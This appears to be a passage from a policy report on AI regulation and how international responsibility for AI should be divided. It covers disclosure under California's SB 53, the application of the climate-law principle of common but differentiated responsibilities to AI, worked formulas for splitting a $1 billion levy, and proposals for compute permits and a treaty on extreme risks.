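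The revenue test can also exempt a well-funded developer from some requirements. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no product might train a model on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and use it only to speed up its own research. In California it would be a frontier developer, so it would have to report critical incidents. But because it has no revenue, it would not have to publish a risk framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though all its use of the model is internal. Investment or spending on compute would be a better test than sales for a company like this. The $500 million threshold makes sense for a university or a small firm that could not afford a compliance department, but few of those can pay for 10²⁶ FLOP.

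### What secrecy protects

Developers object that disclosure can help attackers and rivals. A detailed account of how a company guards its model's weights would help a thief, and an exact description of a safety filter might show someone how to get around it. Details of training methods would be valuable to rivals.

The laws protect sensitive information mainly by separating what regulators see from what the public sees. The European Commission must protect trade secrets and security information it obtains while supervising companies. Companies can generally redact their published risk frameworks, and California keeps the summaries on internal use confidential. These protections answer most of the objection to telling a regulator, provided the regulator can keep its files secure.

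American companies can also argue that the AI laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Alston & Bird think the outcome of a challenge is uncertain. Companies already have to report on workplace safety, clinical trials and chemical plants, which suggests that the AI laws may survive. But SB 53 reaches further into a company's internal assessments and plans than such rules usually do. A court might well treat a confidential filing more leniently than a forced publication.

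Secrecy is harder to justify for facts that would help neither a thief nor a competitor. The AI Office sent its copyright questions to more than 30 companies, all of which had failed to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary would be of little help to someone trying to break into their systems. Fear of lawsuits from authors may explain some of the silence better than security concerns do.

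California requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The Office of Emergency Services will know which developer sent each report, but Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the office's annual report to the legislature and governor will be "anonymized and aggregated". The law covers so few companies that even a short description might reveal which one was involved, so the office may have to remove nearly everything except the total number of incidents. It could publish the number at each company without revealing technical details, but the legislature would first have to change the law.

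## Proposals to divide responsibility among nations

The AI laws in Europe, California and New York regulate companies. They don't settle what countries owe each other, such as who should pay to train AI regulators in Kenya, or whether China should accept the same limits as the United States. Several proposals address such questions with a principle from climate law called common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share the duty to deal with a common problem, but some must do more than others.

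Each country's share depends mostly on what governments choose to count. If countries split a $1 billion bill according to where the world's AI computers are, the United States would pay about $750 million, compared with about $260 million if they split it by the size of their economies.

### CBDR in climate law

Governments adopted CBDR in 1992 in two texts with different wording. The Rio Declaration, which isn't binding, gives two reasons for rich countries to take the lead: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the money and technology they have. The UN climate convention is binding, and its article on CBDR mentions only "respective capabilities". Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, explains the difference by negotiators' greater caution about a text with legal force. (Rajamani, a law professor at Oxford, had acted as counsel for the island state of Vanuatu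 in the court case described below.)

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle through a list of countries that had to limit their emissions. All other countries counted as developing and had no target. The list roughly matched the OECD's membership at the time, and countries had largely put themselves on it. A country that wasn't on it could grow rich and still have no target. Rajamani blames this form of differentiation for the protocol's demise.

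Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge and explains why it is "fair and ambitious". Every five years governments review only their collective progress, so no official body decides whether a particular country is doing its share. Rajamani finds that countries mostly pick the indicators of fairness that suit them.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Such opinions aren't binding, but they are very influential. The judges concluded that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities takes account of past and current emissions as well as present capabilities and national circumstances. This resolved a long dispute in which rich countries had resisted any mention of historical responsibility. The judges cited figures showing that developed countries produced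 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%.

The judges also held that a country's status as developed or developing can change. They described a spectrum, with a middle group of states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which are now large emitters. Judge Xue, who is Chinese, counted 110 countries in the middle and objected that no credible criteria define the group. Rajamani agrees, but points out that the climate treaties have never had such criteria for the other groups.

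The judges didn't explain in their opinion how to weigh past emissions against present capabilities. When they discussed how much care each state must take to prevent harm, they relied mainly on capabilities. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* criticizes this choice because a poor country's claim for money looks more like a request for charity if history has little practical effect. It also describes who benefits from each emphasis. European governments tend to stress present capabilities, which puts pressure on other large emitters such as China, while a bloc of wealthier developing countries stresses history. Small island states need the argument from history to claim compensation and the argument from capabilities to get all countries to cut emissions quickly.

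### Carbon Majors and a company-by-company bill

The Carbon Majors studies avoid the argument about countries by assigning emissions to companies. In the 2014 study that began this work, Richard Heede traced 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane released between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. Most of these emissions came from customers burning the fuel, but Heede counted them towards the producer. If a German driver burns petrol made from Saudi Aramco's oil, the emissions count towards Aramco under this method and towards Germany in national accounts. States own many of the 90 producers, so the method doesn't completely separate companies from governments.

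Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips could support a rough division of costs among developers. If $1 billion were divided among users in proportion to their use of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, OpenAI would pay $109 million, Google DeepMind $99 million, Anthropic $74 million, Meta's frontier lab $62 million and SpaceXAI $38 million. Thousands of other users, whom nobody has fully identified, would pay the remaining $620 million or so.

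This is only half of Heede's method. Heede also held producers responsible for what their customers did with the fuel, so a true equivalent would hold AI developers responsible for the harm that people do with their models. Nobody has a measure of that harm comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the incident databases are far too incomplete to supply one.

### Grading countries by emissions, capacity or role

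The proposal closest to the original principle is Ray's (2022) call, in *Common but Different Futures*, to revive and overhaul CBDR to deal with the climate harm from AI's own emissions. Ray, then at the Observer Research Foundation in India, worried that a few countries were getting most of the benefits of AI while rich ones set the terms of the debate about its emissions. Developing countries that stayed out of that debate could end up with rules written by others and new forms of "emissions dumping".

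Ray also asked for better local data, since regional totals can mislead. Asia-Pacific was the fastest-growing data-centre market, but most of its data centres were in richer economies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore.

A rule for AI emissions based on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) would still need a way to determine whose emissions they are. Attributing them to the host country, for example, would make Bangladesh responsible for all the emissions from the hypothetical Bangladeshi cluster, which is the opposite of what Ray wants.

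The World Internet Conference wants to apply the principle to AI governance in general. Its 2025 report, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes that each country's obligations depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation". The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. The report criticizes the present system for making developing countries bear heavy costs to comply with rules they had little part in writing.

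The three criteria have no weights, though, and they can conflict. A rich country with few AI laws would have heavy duties under the first criterion but light ones under the third. It would be odd to give a government lighter duties because it had neglected to regulate.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, sort countries by what they do with AI. They count perhaps two to four real "developer states", where companies build general-purpose models, and call most others "deployer states", where companies and public bodies mainly adapt and use them. Countries whose companies heavily modify models built by others fall in a grey zone between the two.

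This division has the practical advantage of matching each government's responsibility to what it can enforce. Kenya can write rules for OpenAI, much as the EU does, but a small state usually can't reach the people responsible or seize the company's assets. Kenya can, however, inspect a Nairobi bank that uses OpenAI's model to approve loans. The United States would therefore be responsible for how developers test their models, and Kenya for how its banks use them.

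The boundary between developers and deployers can shift quickly. Hacker and his co-authors argue that a company becomes a developer if it removes a model's safeguards, even if the change costs very little. One small firm that does this to a downloaded model could therefore leave a deployer state with a developer's problems but no additional government experts to deal with them.

### Four kinds of country in the Global South

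Proposals that divide the world into North and South treat very different countries alike. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that the South is not one bloc and sort its countries by capability and by what their governments want from AI:

| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most members of the African Union | Using AI for development |
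| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Adapting outside rules on safety |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Technological and regulatory independence |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and UN bodies |

The differences affect who should pay. The United Arab Emirates could easily contribute to a fund that helps Fiji, but a rule that exempts the whole South would make both countries recipients. Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will act together as a third force beside the great powers. They expect looser coalitions on particular issues, such as data in local languages or the price of computing.

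Their categories are still coarse. ASEAN includes Singapore, where Microsoft estimates that 64% of working-age people use AI, and Cambodia, where the figure is about 6%.

Cai and Guan recommend a multilateral "financing window" to build capacity, contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier, and phased rules for governments that can't yet enforce them. They care less about seats at international meetings than about whether a country can evaluate a model or regulate what its ministries buy.

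### The Global Fund on AI

In 2024, an advisory body to the United Nations Secretary-General recommended a Global Fund on AI to help developing nations adapt to the technology. Wendy Hall, a member of the body, warned that without such a fund the world could repeat its mistake on climate change, according to the Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. In her view, rich countries had dealt with climate change in a way that left the Global South unable to do the same.

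The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that member states asked for "innovative voluntary financing options". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reports that the Secretary-General responded in July 2025 with a fund to secure a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models for every country. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true if the company's revenue is above $300 billion.

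The fund's modest target, split equally, would provide about $25 million for each of the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A cluster of 1,024 H100 chips would cost roughly $30 million at $30,000 a chip, excluding the building and electricity. The fund could pay for training, datasets and rented computing in many countries, but not for a data centre in each.

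The fund's design resembles the Paris Agreement more than the Kyoto Protocol, since contributors would decide for themselves what to give. A voluntary fund is easier to agree on because it doesn't need a formula, but without one, a country or company that gives nothing hasn't broken any rule.

### Dividing $1 billion

Suppose governments did want a formula and had to raise $1 billion. The table divides it among the United States, China and everyone else, in millions of dollars:

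| Rule | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute, March 2025 | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| Location of AI compute, newer estimate | 720 | 100 | 180 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 551 | 327 | 121 |
| Economic output at market exchange rates | 260 | 170 | 570 |
| Economic output adjusted for local prices | 150 | 200 | 650 |

The first row uses the 75/15/10 split from the study of AI supercomputers, and the third uses the UN panel's count of 107 notable models:

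59 / 107 × $1 billion ≈ $551 million for the United States

China's 35 models cost it $327 million, and the other 13 cost the rest of the world $121 million. Because of rounding, the amounts add up to $1 million less than the total. The fourth row uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates of that year's GDP, which were about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China, and $117 trillion for the world. The last row adjusts for a dollar buying more in China than in the United States, which makes China's bill larger than the American one.

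Changing the rule would affect these bills much more than improving the data would. Replacing the old compute estimate with the newer one saves the United States $30 million, while switching from compute to economic output at market rates saves it $490 million, about 16 times as much.

Each government can therefore find a defensible principle that favors it. American negotiators would prefer to divide the bill by economic output, which they could describe as ability to pay. China would owe the least if the bill were based on the location of compute and the most if it were based on notable models. The European Union had about 4.6% of the compute in the supercomputer study but produces about 18% of the world's output, so it would owe $46 million under the compute rule and around $180 million under the output rule. European governments that support a levy in principle might reconsider after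 seeing the formula.

Other plausible measures give stranger results. Cai and Guan cite a directory that lists 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, and 369 in China. Charging by the number of data centres would make Germany pay more than China. Cai and Guan also report private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. By that measure the United States would owe 23 times as much as China, partly because the figures exclude government money.

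The ICJ's reading of CBDR suggests mixing contribution and capability. Giving equal weight to compute in 2025 and economic output at market rates produces these shares:

United States: 0.5 × 750 + 0.5 × 260 = $505 million

China: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 170 = $160 million

Rest of the world: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 570 = $335 million

China's bill hardly depends on the weights, because its two figures are close. The United States and the rest of the world would have to argue over them, and each additional 10 percentage points of weight on compute would move about $49 million onto the American bill. The court's opinion does not specify what the weights should be.

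### Whether compute can stand in for emissions

A country's share of compute is a poor guide to the harm it causes, because an hour of computing might screen patients for eye disease or write scam messages. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the planet by the same amount whoever releases it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" but proposes regulating it in a similar way to carbon emissions.

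Under Christoph's proposal, a regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to buy tradable permits. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. In a hypothetical example, a permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $1 million, and two companies each want to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The safer company has a multiplier of 0.8 and needs 80 permits. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150, which cost $70 million more and give it an incentive to improve its safeguards. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

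The multiplier makes the charge fairer but loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. People can agree on how to count chips, but evaluators would have to rate numerically how dangerous a model is before its developer has finished training it, and the developer would have a lot of money at stake in the rating. Christoph also acknowledges that companies might split their training into pieces to stay below the threshold.

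Another reply is that a duty to help needn't depend on having caused harm. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) already assigns duties partly by capability. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) base the duty on human rights law instead. They argue that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges countries to cooperate in closing the AI gap. They would judge policies by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries gain capacity. This approach avoids having to measure harm, but the United States, the largest potential contributor, has never ratified the covenant and could say that the duty doesn't apply to it.

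Historical responsibility also means less for chips than for carbon. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and the ICJ's figures go back to 1850. The amount of AI computing capacity that companies install each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If it had always grown at that pace, chips sold in the last two years would make up 84% of all those ever sold:

1 − 1 / 2.5² = 0.84

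Past and present shares of compute are therefore nearly the same, so AI negotiators could skip the argument over historical responsibility that has occupied climate lawyers for three decades. They would still face other historical claims, such as those from authors whose books developers copied.

### Sending governments the bill for companies

A levy on the United States would fall on American taxpayers, most of whom have never trained an AI model, so the Carbon Majors approach of assigning responsibility to companies looks fairer. The companies could afford a $1 billion levy, which is about 0.13% of the $770 billion that the UN panel expected five American firms to invest in 2026.

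The usual reply is that treaties bind states, and a state can pass the cost on. The United States could pay its $750 million by taxing chips or auctioning permits. But it could instead cut foreign aid by the same amount, and a treaty that set only national totals would not prevent that. A rule on where the money comes from would be harder to negotiate, but it would do more to change how companies behave.

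National shares also depend on which country each company belongs to. This is unclear for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. For a levy on compute, the relevant country is the one where the chips are located. For a duty to test models before release, the government best placed to act is probably the one with authority over the people who decide on the release, and in Google's case that could be two governments.

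### Where China belongs

The climate treaties treat China as a developing country, but in AI it is one of the two clearest developer states. Even Cai and Guan, writing in Shanghai, group it with the United States and the EU as technologically advanced. The World Internet Conference's criteria would allow either classification, depending on whether China's level of development or its technology counted for more.

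If China were exempt from the compute-based levy as a developing country and the others covered its share in proportion, the American bill would rise from $750 million to $882 million, and the rest of the world's from $100 million to $118 million. American negotiators would almost certainly refuse. China would also find it hard to claim a leading role in writing the rules for frontier models while arguing that it is too poor to follow the strictest of them.

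Climate negotiators have already argued over how to divide responsibility among nations. When the Paris Agreement added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), China and India read it as changing nothing, while the United States read it as allowing countries to move between groups. The judges of the International Court of Justice came closer to the American reading.

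A formula avoids the problem better than a list does, because a country's share could rise each year with its compute or income without anyone having to declare that it was no longer a developing country. A formula is needed more in AI than in climate policy because countries' positions change so fast. By 2030, for example, the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could put the United Arab Emirates near the top of a ranking of countries by AI compute.

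### Exemptions and the weakest country

If poorer countries had lighter safety duties, a developer could train a risky model in one of them. The World Internet Conference says a gap in one country's rules can endanger everyone, and calls this the "barrel effect" because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. Its report doesn't explain how to reconcile this risk with giving countries different obligations.

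The danger depends on what the exemption covers. Letting countries pay different amounts is fairly safe, because a levy of $1 billion on 16 million H100e comes to about $63 a year for each, too little to make anyone move a data centre. Letting them set different limits on what developers may do is not safe, because a rule that stopped a training run for six months would be a much stronger reason to move, particularly if a rival was about to release a better model.

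Governments could also attach the duties to the company or the product. The EU already does this by regulating models placed on its market, wherever they were trained. This approach doesn't cover developers that keep their models for internal use. It also depends on the market being too valuable to abandon, so a country with a small market, such as Cambodia, couldn't rely on it alone.

### Identical duties in return for access

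There is a strong case for holding every state to the same rules, instead of giving states different obligations, when a risk would endanger people in every country. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding agreement that would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, leaving everything else to voluntary or national measures.

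The agreement would cover only systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Stauffacher compares this with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left the others to national regulators. The duties would depend on what a system can do, whether it is American, Chinese, European or open. Stauffacher thinks rivals could accept such terms because nobody would be exempt.

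Identical duties would still affect countries very unequally. Most have no company near the threshold and would give up nothing today, but they would lose the option of building such systems freely later, as the leaders had already done. Stauffacher expects these countries to refuse if the leaders seem to be blocking others from catching up.

The agreement would therefore come with access to AI. Stauffacher suggests help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Some of the computing would need to be local. In June 2026, attackers struck data centres in the Gulf because the centres supported one side's military, and the failures spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

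The model for this exchange is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher also treats the treaty as a warning, since many governments in the Global South think the promise was never properly kept. A promise of access to AI would be credible only if the access were "real, funded, and early."

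Another reason to be careful with the comparison is that the nuclear treaty doesn't impose identical duties. It let the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, which gave it a fixed list much like Kyoto's. An AI agreement that let existing frontier developers carry on while forbidding newcomers would repeat that arrangement, even if its wording were neutral. To be neutral in practice, it would have to be able to stop OpenAI or DeepSeek as readily as a new laboratory in Brazil.

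Open models are the cheapest form of access, but nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. If open models cross the threshold, the agreement would have to restrict the kind of release that made it attractive to poorer countries. Stauffacher's partial answer is that adapting existing open models brings most of the development benefits anyway. That is probably right for a health service in Tanzania, at least while the open models below the threshold keep improving.

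Even if all nations accept the same duties, some will also need more help to meet them. A government with no AI specialists can promise to prevent dangerous training on its territory, but it can't check whether anyone is doing it. The funds that Guterres, Christoph, and Cai and Guan propose could pay for that capacity, and the states that know most about frontier models would have to share some of their knowledge. For now, governments are mostly at the discussion stage. The first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, aimed to shape future frameworks rather than produce a binding treaty, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.
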